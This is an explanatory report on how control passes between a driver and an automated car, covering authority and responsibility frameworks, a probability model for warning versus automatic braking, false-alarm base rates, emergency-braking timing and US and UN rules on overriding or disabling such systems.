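# Transfer of control between driver and car when the automation is more capable than the driver

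## Who controls the car: authority, ability and responsibility

A modern car can brake, steer and accelerate without its driver, for a fraction of a second or for a whole stretch of motorway. Engineers call each switch between driver and computer a transfer of control. Many transfers are simple, as when the driver presses a button and cruise control takes over the speed. They are harder when the car can do something that the driver can't at that moment, such as braking in the last second before a rear-end crash or noticing a car hidden in the blind spot. Someone has to decide in advance whether the car should then take control, how firmly it should hold control, and how the driver gets it back.

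Suppose a driver at 100 km/h looks away from the road just as the car ahead brakes hard. At that speed, the driver's car covers about 27.8 metres every second. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to look up, grasp what is happening and press the brake (an illustrative figure, since real reaction times vary a good deal), the car travels 27.8 × 1.5, or about 42 metres, before it begins to slow.

Now suppose the gap was 30 metres and both cars brake at 8 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road. In the 1.5 seconds before the driver brakes, the car ahead slows by 12 m/s and the gap shrinks to 21 metres. Both cars then slow at the same rate, so the driver is still closing at 12 m/s and hits the car ahead 1.75 seconds later, with a speed difference of 43 km/h. If a machine had begun to brake after half a second instead, the delay would have used up 14 metres of the gap and the car would have stopped with 16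 metres to spare. Driving skill does not affect this result, so a rally champion who was looking elsewhere would have had the same crash.

### Four terms and how they fit together

Flemisch and colleagues (2012) built a framework that separates what the driver and the machine can do, what they may do, what they actually do, and what they are responsible for. *A review and framework of Control Authority Transitions in automated driving* (Lu and de Winter, 2015) draws on this framework.

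Ability means having the means or skill to perceive a situation, choose a suitable action and carry it out. It includes resources such as time, so the driver in the example lacks the ability to avoid the crash, however well they normally drive.

Authority is what the driver or the machine is allowed to do. Designers usually grant it beforehand, within what the law permits. Authority to perform a task is separate from authority to change who performs it. For example, ordinary cruise control has authority over the speed once the driver switches it on, but it is not allowed to switch itself on.

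Control means actually influencing events so that they go the way one wants. It normally requires a closed loop, in which whoever is in control perceives the situation, chooses an action, carries it out and perceives the result. When a driver looks away from the road with a foot still on the accelerator, the loop is open because the driver is acting without seeing the result.

Responsibility includes both a duty to act before an event and having to answer for what happened afterwards. The responsibility a driver feels can differ from what a court later assigns. Since a machine cannot be held accountable, its share of responsibility falls to the people and companies behind it.

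The central claim of the framework is that the four must be consistent with each other. Roughly:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

No one should have authority to do more than they are able to do, or be responsible for more than they had authority to do. Control should lie with a partner, either the driver or the automation, that has enough ability and authority for it, and whoever had more control should bear more responsibility. These are rules for designers, not measurements, and people rarely describe responsibility in percentages before an accident.

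Designers and lawmakers can break the rule by holding people responsible for what they are unable to do. Blaming the distracted driver for not braking within half a second, for example, would assign responsibility without ability. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, doubt that it is wise to blame a person in such a case merely because that person held all the authority. In aviation, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed because their crews could not overcome the effects of an automatic flight-control function, according to Mumaw, a human-factors researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center. If the crews remained responsible for those flights, they were responsible for something they could not control in practice.

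A person in the driver's seat would have responsibility without authority if the car did all the driving and accepted no input, but the law still treated that person as the driver.

Authority without ability is more common, and sometimes deliberate. The European research project HAVEit built highly automated test vehicles around 2010. In an emergency, the automation could take over without asking if the driver would have reacted too late. The driver kept the authority to take control back, even though the automation had intervened only because the driver was unable to respond in time. The engineers knew this was inconsistent but accepted it because the law at the time required that a driver could always overrule the automation.

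The reverse case, ability without authority, does not break the rule, but it can waste a machine's abilities. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) discusses devices that warn airline pilots of terrain, wind shear or other aircraft. These devices could detect dangers that the crew might miss, but they could not fly the avoiding manoeuvre, so the response depended on the pilot.

### Trading, sharing and overriding

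A driver and a car can divide a task in two ways. Under traded control, they perform it at different times, so either the driver brakes or the car does. Under shared control, they perform it at the same time, as when both apply force to the steering wheel. The distinction goes back to research on remotely operated underwater machines, some of them with mechanical arms. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), an operator could hand the computer a whole job, such as taking a nut off a bolt, or work on it together with the computer.

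They also distinguished four roles for the computer. When it shares control, it can relieve the operator by making the work easier, or extend what the operator can normally do. When it receives control in a trade, it can back the operator up by standing ready in case the operator fails, or it can replace the operator. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when it calculates that a collision is imminent, is a backup. A system that nudges the steering wheel to keep the car in its lane relieves the driver. Engineers disagree about whether sharing or trading control is better for an emergency swerve.

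It also matters who starts the transfer. Lu and de Winter sort transfers by who initiates them and who is in control afterwards:

| Who starts it | Who controls the car afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Driver | The driver notices that the automation has failed and takes over |
| Driver | Machine | The driver chooses to hand over the driving |
| Machine | Driver | The automation reaches its limits and calls on the driver |
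| Machine | Machine | The driver has a heart attack and the automation takes control |

In the first and last rows, whoever starts the transfer also ends up in control, and is usually prepared for it. In the middle rows, the driver or the car receives control from the other and may be unprepared. This can be dangerous for a driver who has stopped watching the road.

The last row covers the transfers at issue when the machine is the more capable partner, in which the machine takes authority without a request from the driver. Lu and de Winter are concerned with lasting changes of driving state, whereas an emergency stop is over in seconds, but in both cases the machine decides and acts. In an emergency stop, the machine determines whether and when to intervene, and, as Inagaki and Sheridan stress, the human is not in command for that short time.

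The driver is left with the override, an input that cancels or overpowers what the machine is doing, such as turning the wheel against a resisting force. Designers settle this question of authority long before the emergency, when they decide whether an override exists and how much effort it takes.

A transfer can also fail because the driver's belief about who is in control doesn't match what the car's software has recorded. If the driver believes the car is steering while the software registers the driver as steering, nobody steers and the car may crash. If both try to steer, they push against each other, which is unpleasant, but the car can end the conflict by yielding to the driver.

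### The principle that the human has the last word

Aviation held firmly that the human should prevail. Inagaki and Sheridan trace the assumption that the human is responsible, and therefore in command, to Billings and to David Woods, who wrote about experience from other industries in NASA's workshop volume *Flight deck automation*. Billings's first principle is that the human operator must be in command, and many of his other principles follow from it. To command, a pilot must be involved in the flight, and to be involved, the pilot must have information. The pilot must also be able to monitor the automation, so it must behave predictably.

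Billings supports the principle by arguing that pilots need authority because they are responsible for the safety of the flight. US regulations give the pilot in command almost unlimited authority for this reason. He adds that both automation and aircraft fail in ways nobody foresaw. His examples include the 1989 engine failure of a DC-10 at Sioux City, for which no designer had written a procedure. He argues that people can cope with such events because they can pick out signals from noise, reason under uncertainty and draw on analogies when they lack relevant experience. Computers of his day could do this only in narrow, well-understood domains, and he thought they might never do better.

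The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) turned the principle into a design rule. Under *Ch3 Automation*, a chapter of its human factors standard, no automated system may remove the user from command, and the user must be able to override it. The reasons, both from Billings, are that the user is responsible for the task and that automation can fail.

Similarly, Article 13.1 of the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires every driver to have the vehicle under control in all circumstances. Inagaki and Sheridan reason that if this means the human must always be in control, a car that brakes by itself is not allowed.

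Some of these arguments from the cockpit are weaker when a driver has only 1.5 seconds to respond to a car braking ahead. The argument from responsibility weakens most. It holds that drivers need authority because they will answer for the result, but authority is useless to a driver who has no time to exercise it. The consistent remedy would then be to relieve the driver of some responsibility instead. The argument from human resourcefulness weakens too, since reasoning by analogy takes time that the driver does not have. The argument from machine failure is just as strong, because a car that brakes by itself can be wrong, and the driver will have little chance to correct it.

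Even Billings wrote that designers must use automation where a task is so time-critical that people may be unable to perform it effectively. He also wanted automated systems to monitor the pilot, because people fail unpredictably too. Inagaki and Sheridan go further and hold that the principle of final human authority is correct in some contexts and incorrect in others. Lu and de Winter stay closer to the principle, recommending that automation act without human consent only where a person would otherwise come to harm. The two positions lead to the same action in the example of the distracted driver, but they differ on where the burden of proof lies. Neither settles whether a car that overrules its driver remains under what philosophers call meaningful human control.

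### What "more capable" means

All of this applies even if the machine is not a better driver than a person overall. In the example, the machine is better only at braking when the gap is closing and the driver is inattentive, and only for perhaps two seconds. Once the driver is looking at the road again, the driver may be better at it. The machine's ability also varies. In HAVEit, when poor conditions degraded the sensors, the highly automated mode became unavailable and the driver had to choose among the lower modes.

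Engineers in this field often compare the car to a horse. A horse is stronger and faster than its rider and may shy from a danger before the rider notices it. The rider still decides where they go. The comparison is loose, but it illustrates how a car can have a real, brief advantage over its driver without having general authority.

### Errors of the driver and errors of the machine

Inagaki and Sheridan divide a driver's possible actions into those the situation requires, those it permits and those it forbids. For each action, the car's computer either detects the driver doing it or does not. The driver needs help in two of the resulting combinations. The first is a failure to act, in which the driver does not take a required action, such as braking. The second is a wrong action, in which the driver does something forbidden, such as steering into a lane where a faster car is coming up from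 behind.

Failing to act and acting wrongly have overlapping causes. The driver may not have noticed the danger, may have noticed but misread it, or may have misjudged what would happen next. Inattention tends to result in a failure to act, while drivers who misunderstand the traffic tend to take the wrong action. A driver who understands the situation correctly can still fail to act because too little time is left.

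The machine has to respond differently to the two errors. When the driver fails to act, it can supply the missing action, often without having to overcome any contrary input. When the driver takes a wrong action, it has to oppose something the driver is doing on purpose. It can block the action so that the driver cannot override it (hard protection), or resist it, for instance by stiffening the steering wheel, while still letting the driver push through (soft protection). For either error it could also just warn the driver, but warnings take time and drivers do not always heed them.

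The machine can make two kinds of error. It can intervene when there is no danger, which is a false activation, or fail to intervene when there is danger, which is a missed detection. The harm from a false activation depends on what the machine does. A needless warning annoys the driver, a needless emergency stop may cause a rear-end collision, and needless hard protection stops the driver from making a safe lane change.

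A missed detection can leave a driver who has come to depend on the system worse off than one in a car without it. Billings describes two airliners, a Northwest MD-82 at Detroit and a Delta 727 at Dallas, whose crews apparently did not check the aircraft's configuration before take-off. The automatic warning that should have caught the omission also failed. He suggests that long experience with a reliable device may have changed how the crews worked, so that they came to use a backup as their main defence.

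With a given set of sensors, designers can reduce missed dangers only by accepting more false alarms. Billings described how early ground proximity warnings in aircraft gave so many false alarms that some crews distrusted a genuine one, with fatal results. A car that acts instead of warning can work even if the driver distrusts it, but its false activations do more damage than false alarms. The case for letting it act therefore depends on how often it misses a danger and how often it acts when there is none.

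## Should the machine warn or act? A probability model

Inagaki and Sheridan put error rates into formulas to compare a car that only warns its driver with one that acts. They argue that a machine may have to take authority on its own judgement even in a human-centred design, where the human is normally in command. Drivers may ignore a warning or respond too late, so a car that acts will save some drivers whom a warning alone would not. The formulas allow for mistakes by the car's computer, because the argument would be trivial if the computer were always right.

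### When the driver fails to act

When a driver looks away just as the car ahead brakes, the computer first classifies the traffic situation as safe or unsafe. Only if the result is "unsafe" does it check whether the driver is braking, and it intervenes if the driver appears to be doing nothing. The traffic check comes first because a driver who isn't braking is usually doing nothing wrong.

The computer can misjudge whether the situation is unsafe or whether the driver is acting. Inagaki and Sheridan write U for an unsafe situation, S for a safe one, A for a driver who is acting, and NA for one who isn't. The same letters in quotation marks stand for the computer's classification. P("U" | U) is the probability that the computer classifies an unsafe situation as unsafe, and P("U" | S) is the probability that it classifies a safe one as unsafe.

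Automatic braking prevents the crash if both checks are right:

P(action prevents crash) = P("U" | U) × P("NA" | NA)

With a warning, the driver also has to respond:

P(warning prevents crash) = P("U" | U) × P("NA" | NA) × P(driver responds | warning)

Suppose, for illustration, that the computer detects 95% of dangers and recognises 99% of inactive drivers, and that 70% of drivers heed a warning. A car that brakes then prevents 0.95 × 0.99, or 94%, of the crashes that would otherwise happen, and a car that only warns prevents 0.94 × 0.70, or 66%. Out of every 100 such crashes, braking prevents 28 more than warning does.

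The 70% may be too high. Forkenbrock, Snyder and colleagues (2011), in *A Test Track Protocol for Assessing Forward Collision Warning Driver-Vehicle Interface Effectiveness*, had 64 drivers follow another car while doing tasks that drew their eyes off the road. During the last task, the car ahead swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary balloon car. One of eight types of warning went off about 2.1 seconds before the driver would have hit it. Warnings that included a tug on the seat belt worked best, but drivers still crashed in 17 of the 32 trials with them. If only 15 of 32 warnings work, the illustrative 66% drops to 44%.

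In the model, a warning can never prevent more crashes than action, because the formula for a warning is the formula for action multiplied by a factor that cannot exceed 1. This follows almost directly from Inagaki and Sheridan's assumptions that the brakes work whenever the computer applies them and that braking in response to a correct detection is enough to avoid the crash. They also leave out the possibility that a driver who looks up at a warning might steer around the obstacle when it is too late to brake.

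### When the driver takes the wrong action

Suppose a driver is about to change lanes and hasn't noticed a faster car coming up from behind. The computer now runs the checks in reverse order. It first looks for signs that the driver intends to change lanes, and it checks whether the other lane is safe only if it finds them, because a fast car in the next lane is no danger to a driver who isn't moving into it.

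A here means that the driver is about to change lanes, and U that it is unsafe to do so. Hard protection prevents the crash if both checks are right. Soft protection and warnings also depend on the driver giving up the manoeuvre:

P(hard protection prevents crash) = P("A" | A) × P("U" | U)

P(soft protection prevents crash) = P("A" | A) × P("U" | U) × P(driver gives up | soft protection)

P(warning prevents crash) = P("A" | A) × P("U" | U) × P(driver gives up | warning)

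Suppose the computer recognises 80% of intended lane changes and 95% of dangers. If 85% of drivers abandon the lane change when the wheel stiffens and 70% do so when they hear a warning, hard protection prevents 76% of the crashes, soft protection 65% and a warning 53%.

The 80% is lower than the 99% for braking because recognising an intention is harder. The car's electronics register whether the driver is pressing the brake pedal, so Inagaki and Sheridan expect mistakes about braking to be rare. The computer has to infer an intended lane change before the driver turns the wheel, for example from more frequent glances at the side mirror. Drivers also look in the mirror for other reasons, so the computer will sometimes detect an intention that isn't there. It could wait until the driver starts to steer, but the driver would then have less time to understand a warning and respond.

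Monitoring the driver's attention instead of a specific intention raises a similar problem. A report from the Volpe Center, a US Department of Transportation research centre, describes a system that adapted its warnings to whether the driver was paying attention. Forward collision warnings fell by 60 to 70%, but difficulty in tracking the driver's head was a major cause of the unnecessary warnings that remained.

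### The same errors with different consequences

For each type of driver error, all forms of support make mistakes equally often. The mistake occurs in the checks, before the computer warns or acts, so the choice between warning and acting affects only the consequences:

| Actual situation | Probability of a needless intervention | If the car warns | If the car acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger ahead, driver already braking | P("U" \| U) × P("NA" \| A) | The driver may be confused or annoyed | The car brakes somewhat harder than the driver expected |
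| No danger ahead, driver not braking | P("U" \| S) × P("NA" \| NA) | The driver may come to distrust the system | Another car may hit it from behind |
| Driver about to make a safe lane change | P("A" \| A) × P("U" \| S) | The driver may be annoyed | Soft protection makes the driver push harder; hard protection prevents the lane change |
| Lane unsafe, driver not planning to change lanes | P("A" \| NA) × P("U" \| U) | The driver may be annoyed | The driver probably notices nothing |

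In the last row, action is less intrusive than a warning, because a driver who isn't turning the wheel can't feel that it has become stiffer. This advantage disappears if the car also sounds an alert when it stiffens the wheel.

The second and third rows matter more, and both depend on P("U" | S), the rate at which the computer classifies a safe situation as unsafe. Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that designers can easily reduce this rate for lane changes. Engineers tend to prefer false alarms to missed dangers. Drivers also differ in skill and in how much risk they accept, so no single threshold suits every driver. Information about the individual driver might help. In simulations, *Human-Based Risk Model for Improved Driver Support in Interactive Driving Scenarios* (2024) found that adding this information to a risk model reduced false warnings more than missed ones.

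Drivers may not accept a system even if it reduces crashes. In simulator experiments by Inagaki and two colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but had reservations about hard protection against lane changes.

### Testing the assumptions

The formulas multiply probabilities, which is correct only if the two checks fail independently. They may not, since low sun could blind both the road camera and the driver camera. Dependence between the errors makes little difference for crash prevention. If one check is right 95% of the time and the other 99%, both are right 94% to 95% of the time, however their errors are related.

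Whether errors are independent matters more when two of them have to coincide. Suppose the computer wrongly detects an intended lane change in 5% of cases and danger in 1%. If the errors are independent, they coincide in one case in 2,000, and Inagaki and Sheridan call such double failures negligible. If they have a common cause, they could coincide in as many as one case in 100.

Treating each probability as one fixed number is a more serious simplification, because detection varies with what is ahead. Kidd, Anctil and Charlebois (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning Systems*, drove five recent car models towards stationary targets at 50 to 70 km/h. The cars gave fewer and later warnings for vehicles other than passenger cars than for a standard dummy car. Late warnings also leave fewer drivers able to respond in time, so the probability of response falls along with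 the probability of detection.

Drivers also change how they respond as they get to know a system. Nadler, Young and Fisher, in *Evaluation of Two Stage Crash Warning System on Inner City Busses*, illustrate the trade-off with a bus that encounters ten real threats to pedestrians per 100 miles. They compare three settings, using invented probabilities and a cost of $2 million for each pedestrian hit:

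| Setting | Missed threats per 100 miles | False alarms per 100 miles | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least sensitive | 2 | 2 | $456,000 |
| Middle | 1 | 3 | $278,000 |
| Most sensitive | 0.1 | 20 | $439,800 |

The most sensitive setting misses almost nothing but leads to nearly as much harm as the least sensitive one, because each false alarm in the example has a 1% chance of ending in a collision with a pedestrian. Nadler and colleagues question their calculation because drivers will adapt to the mix of true and false alarms.

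It isn't obvious which way drivers will adapt. False alarms reduce trust, but Nadler and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers whose alarms were false half the time crashed less than those with fewer false alarms or none. They suggest that the drivers with the unreliable system trusted it less and paid more attention. In another study Nadler and colleagues cite, drivers responded better to a real emergency if they could understand what had caused earlier needless warnings.

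A car that acts might make its driver less attentive. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, reports that this worry led to emergency braking systems in Japan that reduced the damage from a crash but did not prevent it. He doubts that drivers would rely on an emergency braking system. It works for only a few seconds, so the driver gains no useful free time, and if it fails, the driver has no time to correct the failure.

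The formulas can't settle this question, because the driver's probability of failing to act is an input. They do show how large the effect would have to be to cancel the benefit of the support. With the illustrative figures, automatic braking leaves about 6% of the crashes that would happen without support, so drivers would have to fail to act almost 17 times as often to cancel its benefit. For a car that only warns, three times as often would be enough.

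### How rare danger is

The formulas also leave out how often danger occurs. They give the probability of an intervention when the situation is unsafe and when it is safe, but drivers are in safe situations nearly all the time. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, pointed out that even a sensitive warning system with a low false-alarm rate will therefore mostly warn of collisions that aren't about to happen.

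Suppose a car has 10,000 encounters with other vehicles, and in one of them the danger is real and the driver isn't responding. The computer wrongly detects danger in 1 of every 1,000 safe encounters, so the 9,999 safe encounters produce about ten false alarms. The dangerous one produces at most one true alarm. When the computer intervenes, the chance that the danger is real is therefore only about 9%.

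The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 for true and false alarms to be equally common, and to about 1 in a million for 99 of 100 alarms to be true.

The ratio of false alarms to needed interventions is even worse if the dangerous encounters include some in which the driver is already braking. If drivers brake in time in nine out of ten dangerous encounters, only one in 100,000 encounters requires the machine to intervene, and there are about a hundred false alarms for each needed intervention.

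Real warnings show a similar pattern. In *Evaluating the Associations between Forward Collision Warning Severity and Driving Context* (Seaman, Gershon and colleagues, 2022), analysts reviewed video of 2,033 forward collision warnings from everyday driving in two car models and rated a crash as possible and imminent in only nine cases. The rate was much higher in the Volvo S90 (5 of 243 warnings) than in the Range Rover Evoque (4 of 1,790).

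Few of these warnings were sensor errors. The analysts found only 38 cases with no relevant vehicle, and judged that a crash was unlikely in 1,835 others. Kass's *Unnecessary alarms* also reports that about half of the forward collision alarms in studies of everyday driving were unnecessary, even though the systems had worked as designed. Inagaki and Sheridan's division into safe and unsafe doesn't account for a car ahead that brakes sharply but is about to turn off the road. In that case, the sensors measure the closing speed correctly, but the computer predicts the wrong outcome.

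These figures apply to warnings, and a designer can require stronger evidence before the car brakes. But they show why a high detection rate alone does not justify automatic braking.

### A rule for choosing

In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed comparing people and machines by expected value. Their method combines the rates of misses and false alarms with the value assigned to each outcome and the prior probability of a failure. The following rule applies the same idea to the choice between warning and acting, though it comes from neither their paper nor Inagaki and Sheridan's.

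Suppose the computer has classified the situation as unsafe and the driver as inactive. Let q be the probability that the danger is real given that judgement, and w the share of drivers who heed a warning and so avoid the crash. L is the loss in a crash, c(a) the cost of a false action and c(w) the cost of a false warning. If action always prevents the crash, the expected losses are:

Warning: q(1 − w)L + (1 − q)c(w)

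Action: (1 − q)c(a)

Action is the better choice when its expected loss is smaller, which means:

q(1 − w)L > (1 − q)(c(a) − c(w))

The left side is the expected loss from drivers who don't heed a warning of real danger. The right side is the extra loss from acting when there is no danger.

With the 9% from the base-rate example, w at 70% and a crash loss of 100 units, acting is better than warning as long as the loss from a false action exceeds the loss from a false warning by no more than about 2.9 units. Suppose a false warning does almost no harm, and 1 in 100 needless emergency stops causes a rear-end crash as bad as the one the system is meant to prevent. The expected loss from a false action is then about one unit, so the car should brake even though it will usually be wrong. If 1 in 20 needless stops caused such a crash, the expected loss would be five units, and the car should only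 warn.

This result needs caution because adding up losses doesn't show who bears them, and part of the harm from a needless stop falls on people in the car behind. A driver may also switch the system off if it brakes for nothing ten times for every real emergency, and then it prevents no crashes. The rule treats each intervention separately, so c(a) would have to include this lost protection.

The same comparison works for soft and hard protection if w is replaced by the share of drivers who give up against a stiff wheel. Soft protection makes a mistaken intervention less harmful, but some drivers will also push through when the danger is real. The rule does not account for what a driver's resistance might indicate about whether the machine is right.

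The case for action grows stronger as the last moment for braking approaches. The value of w falls towards zero, and q is higher in the situations that remain because many harmless ones have already resolved themselves. Inagaki and Sheridan note that a computer can reduce its false alarms by waiting for more information, but that a later warning leaves the driver less time to react. A car that brakes by itself loses less by waiting because it doesn't need the driver to react.

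The car can therefore warn early, while the driver can still respond, and brake only if the danger persists. Inagaki proposes such a sequence, in which automatic control comes last, when the driver hasn't corrected the problem or little time is left. If the car waits too long, braking no longer prevents every crash, and the term (1 − w) becomes (a − w), where a is the share of crashes that braking still prevents. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026), which deals with cars that talk to their drivers before handing over control, still lists how much evidence to seek before acting among the unresolved design problems.

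## Emergency braking when the driver has not reacted

Nearly every new car sold in the United States can brake by itself in an emergency. Twenty carmakers promised in 2016 to fit automatic emergency braking (AEB) to at least 95% of their vehicles, and the last of them met the final target in 2026, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers. AEB systems differ a good deal in how well they brake. Their designers also have to choose how early braking starts, because starting early prevents more crashes but takes the decision away from drivers who still had time to act.

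### From detection to standstill

A camera, a radar or both measure the distance to whatever is ahead and how fast the gap is closing. The software then has to identify the object and predict whether the car will hit it. On a bend, for example, a parked car can be straight ahead for a moment even though the road curves past it.

The basic measure of urgency is the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car that approaches a stationary van at 20 m/s (72 km/h) from 40 metres away has two seconds left. The calculation assumes that neither vehicle changes speed, so it can be badly wrong when the vehicle ahead is braking. When the distracted driver is travelling at 100 km/h, 30 metres behind a car that starts to brake at 8 m/s², the gap after half a second is still 29 metres and the closing speed is only 4 m/s, so the calculated time to collision is more than seven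 seconds. If the driver does nothing, the cars will collide 2.2 seconds later. The software therefore has to allow for the other car's deceleration.

In this example, the car behind must start braking within about 1.1 seconds of the car ahead to avoid hitting it. Both cars need the same distance to stop, so the car behind can travel only the 30 metres of the gap before it brakes, which takes 1.08 seconds at 27.8 m/s.

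The car warns the driver before it brakes. UN Regulation 152, which governs AEB for cars and vans in Europe, Japan and other countries that apply it, requires the warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking if the car can foresee the collision that early. In the US, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued the equivalent, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127. In its response to carmakers' objections, NHTSA (2024) explained that manufacturers can choose when the warning comes, as long as it does not come after the braking. The standard requires a visual signal and a pulsing sound, and the car must mute its other audio while the warning sounds.

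A warning of 0.8 seconds is too short for a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to look up and brake. In that case, the car can brake on its own. If the driver brakes in time but too gently, the car can add force. NHTSA describes both functions as automatic emergency braking (AEB), so AEB can either take control from the driver or share it.

Many systems brake gently before they brake hard. Suppose a car approaches a stationary one at 60 km/h and can brake at up to 9 m/s². If it uses only full braking, it has to start 15.4 metres away. If it first brakes at 4 m/s² from 23.3 metres, it can delay full braking until 9.1 metres remain. The car then starts braking almost half a second earlier but starts full braking about half a second later, which leaves more time to confirm the danger from sensor data. If the alarm turns out to be false just before full braking, the car has slowed by only 14 km/h.

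The car releases the brakes once the danger has passed, for instance when the vehicle ahead has driven off. NHTSA expects a system to remain active as long as a collision is imminent. After a complete stop, many cars hold the brakes for only a second or two. The driver then has to press the brake pedal, or a car with an automatic gearbox may creep forward.

This return of control is abrupt. A driver who was looking at a phone three seconds earlier is now stopped in a lane of moving traffic, perhaps without knowing why. If the car has released the brakes and the driver assumes they are still applied, the car is left unbraked.

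### The last moment to brake and the last moment to swerve

A driver can avoid a stationary car by stopping or by steering around it. To stop from speed v at a deceleration a, a car needs a distance of v²/(2a). At speed v it would cover that distance in v/(2a) seconds, so this is the time to collision at which braking must begin:

last moment to brake = v/(2a)

To steer clear, the car has to move sideways by some distance y. With a sideways acceleration a(lateral), this takes:

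last moment to swerve = √(2y/a(lateral))

Speed appears only in the first formula. If the car can brake at 9 m/s² and has to move 2 metres sideways at 7 m/s², swerving takes 0.76 seconds at any speed, while the time needed for braking grows in proportion to speed. The two are equal at about 49 km/h:

| Speed | Last moment to brake | Last moment to swerve | Impact speed if braking starts at the last moment to swerve |
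|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.46 s | 0.76 s | No impact |
| 50 km/h | 0.77 s | 0.76 s | 7 km/h |
| 70 km/h | 1.08 s | 0.76 s | 38 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 1.54 s | 0.76 s | 71 km/h |
| 130 km/h | 2.01 s | 0.76 s | 103 km/h |

At 30 km/h, the car can wait to brake until the driver can no longer steer around the obstacle, and it will still stop in time, so its intervention takes no option away from the driver. At 100 km/h, it must start braking 0.79 seconds before the driver's last chance to swerve, or it will hit the obstacle. If it is designed always to wait until that chance has passed, it will hit the obstacle at 71 km/h when the driver doesn't swerve.

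Automatic emergency braking (AEB) waits partly because a driver who closes in on a slow vehicle may be about to change lanes, or may know that the vehicle is about to turn off. Waiting also reduces false alarms.

Only attentive drivers lose the chance to swerve when the car brakes early. At 100 km/h, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react and is still looking away 1.54 seconds before the collision can't swerve in time anyway. A car that can reliably detect whether its driver is watching the road could therefore brake earlier when the driver is not.

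The crossover at 49 km/h also depends on the assumptions. Few drivers steer hard enough to reach 7 m/s². At 4 m/s² the swerve takes one second, and the crossover rises to 65 km/h. Even at 7 m/s², the formula leaves the car moving sideways at 19 km/h as it clears the obstacle, so the driver needs more room to straighten up. If the car must swerve and straighten up within 2 metres of sideways movement, the manoeuvre takes 1.07 seconds and the crossover is at 69 km/h. A slippery road that halves both accelerations lowers the original crossover from 49 to 35 km/h.

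Brakes also take time to build up force. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the US carmakers' trade group, assumed in a calculation reviewed by NHTSA that deceleration grows by 3 g per second to a peak of 0.9 g (8.8 m/s²). The brakes then take 0.3 seconds to reach full force, which moves the last moment to brake from 100 km/h from 1.54 to about 1.72 seconds before the collision.

If the vehicle ahead is moving at a constant speed, the speed in these formulas is the closing speed. A car at 100 km/h behind a lorry at 80 km/h closes at only 20 km/h, so AEB can start braking as late as 0.31 seconds before the collision would occur. The conflict between braking and swerving therefore arises mainly with stationary or very slow vehicles on fast roads.

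Braking and steering also share the same grip. If a tyre can provide 9 m/s² in total, braking at 4 m/s² leaves about 8 m/s² for steering, so the car can slow down while the driver still has enough grip for the swerve in the table. Braking at the limit leaves almost no grip for steering, so the driver can barely swerve even if free to turn the wheel.

### What the driver may cancel or switch off

UN Regulation 152 allows a driver to cancel a single AEB intervention or to switch AEB off before setting out. The driver must be able to interrupt the warning and the braking, and can do so by any deliberate action that indicates awareness of the emergency, such as flooring the accelerator or operating the indicator. Such an override is evidence that the driver has noticed the danger and is dealing with it, but this evidence is unreliable if the driver pressed the accelerator by mistake.

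The UN regulation also allows manufacturers to provide an off switch, but turning AEB off must take at least two deliberate actions. A warning light must show that the system is off, and AEB must come back on the next time the driver starts the car.

FMVSS 127 is stricter about the switch. Except in certain law enforcement vehicles, it forbids any control whose sole purpose is to deactivate AEB. A control with another purpose, such as selecting a towing mode or low-range four-wheel drive, may deactivate it as a side effect. The car may also switch AEB off if it detects a malfunction, but must notify the driver. As worded, the ban doesn't cover the accelerator or steering wheel, which have other purposes, so a manufacturer could still let the driver use them to override a particular intervention.

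The Alliance and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow a switch for turning AEB off. They said AEB could be inappropriate or dangerous in situations such as off-road driving, race tracks, parades and cycling races with support cars close to the riders. A kayak on the roof that overhangs the windscreen might also trigger the brakes. NHTSA replied that a well-designed system would detect such a load and deactivate itself, and that a racing car made for public roads has to meet the same minimum standards as any other car. It refused the switch mainly on safety grounds, saying that the existing exceptions cover legitimate needs without giving drivers a general way to disable the system. In this report's terms, NHTSA moved the authority to switch AEB off from the driver to the car and its designers.

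Volkswagen also submitted data from more than 30,000 cars in Europe that complied with the UN regulation. Across 12 million trips, drivers switched AEB off more than ten times in only 0.2% of the cars, and on fewer than 0.005% of trips. The petitioners concluded that a switch would reduce safety only slightly. NHTSA answered that roads and driving habits differ between Europe and the United States, and that the petitioners hadn't shown the data to be representative of American drivers. It gave no figures on how often Americans would use a switch.

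The European figures are also a poor guide to what Americans would do. The UN regulation requires cars to avoid a stationary car only up to about 40 km/h, and at higher speeds they only have to slow down enough before the impact. That limit is below the 49 km/h crossover, so a car can meet it by waiting to brake until even an attentive driver could no longer swerve in time. Drivers may leave such a system on because it seldom bothers them. A system that has to avoid collisions at 100 km/h must brake while an attentive driver could still swerve, so drivers might want to switch it off more often. That makes the petitioners' request for a switch more understandable.

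### The dispute over "no contact"

FMVSS 127 requires a car to avoid touching the vehicle ahead in track tests at speeds up to 100 km/h (62 mph), and to avoid pedestrian dummies in daylight and darkness. Outside these tests, AEB must also operate at up to 145 km/h for vehicles and 73 km/h for pedestrians whenever a collision is "imminent". The Alliance asked NHTSA to define that word, but NHTSA declined and said that manufacturers may decide when to apply the brakes as long as their decision is not clearly erroneous. Manufacturers can therefore choose when the car takes control, but it must brake early enough to pass the no-contact tests.

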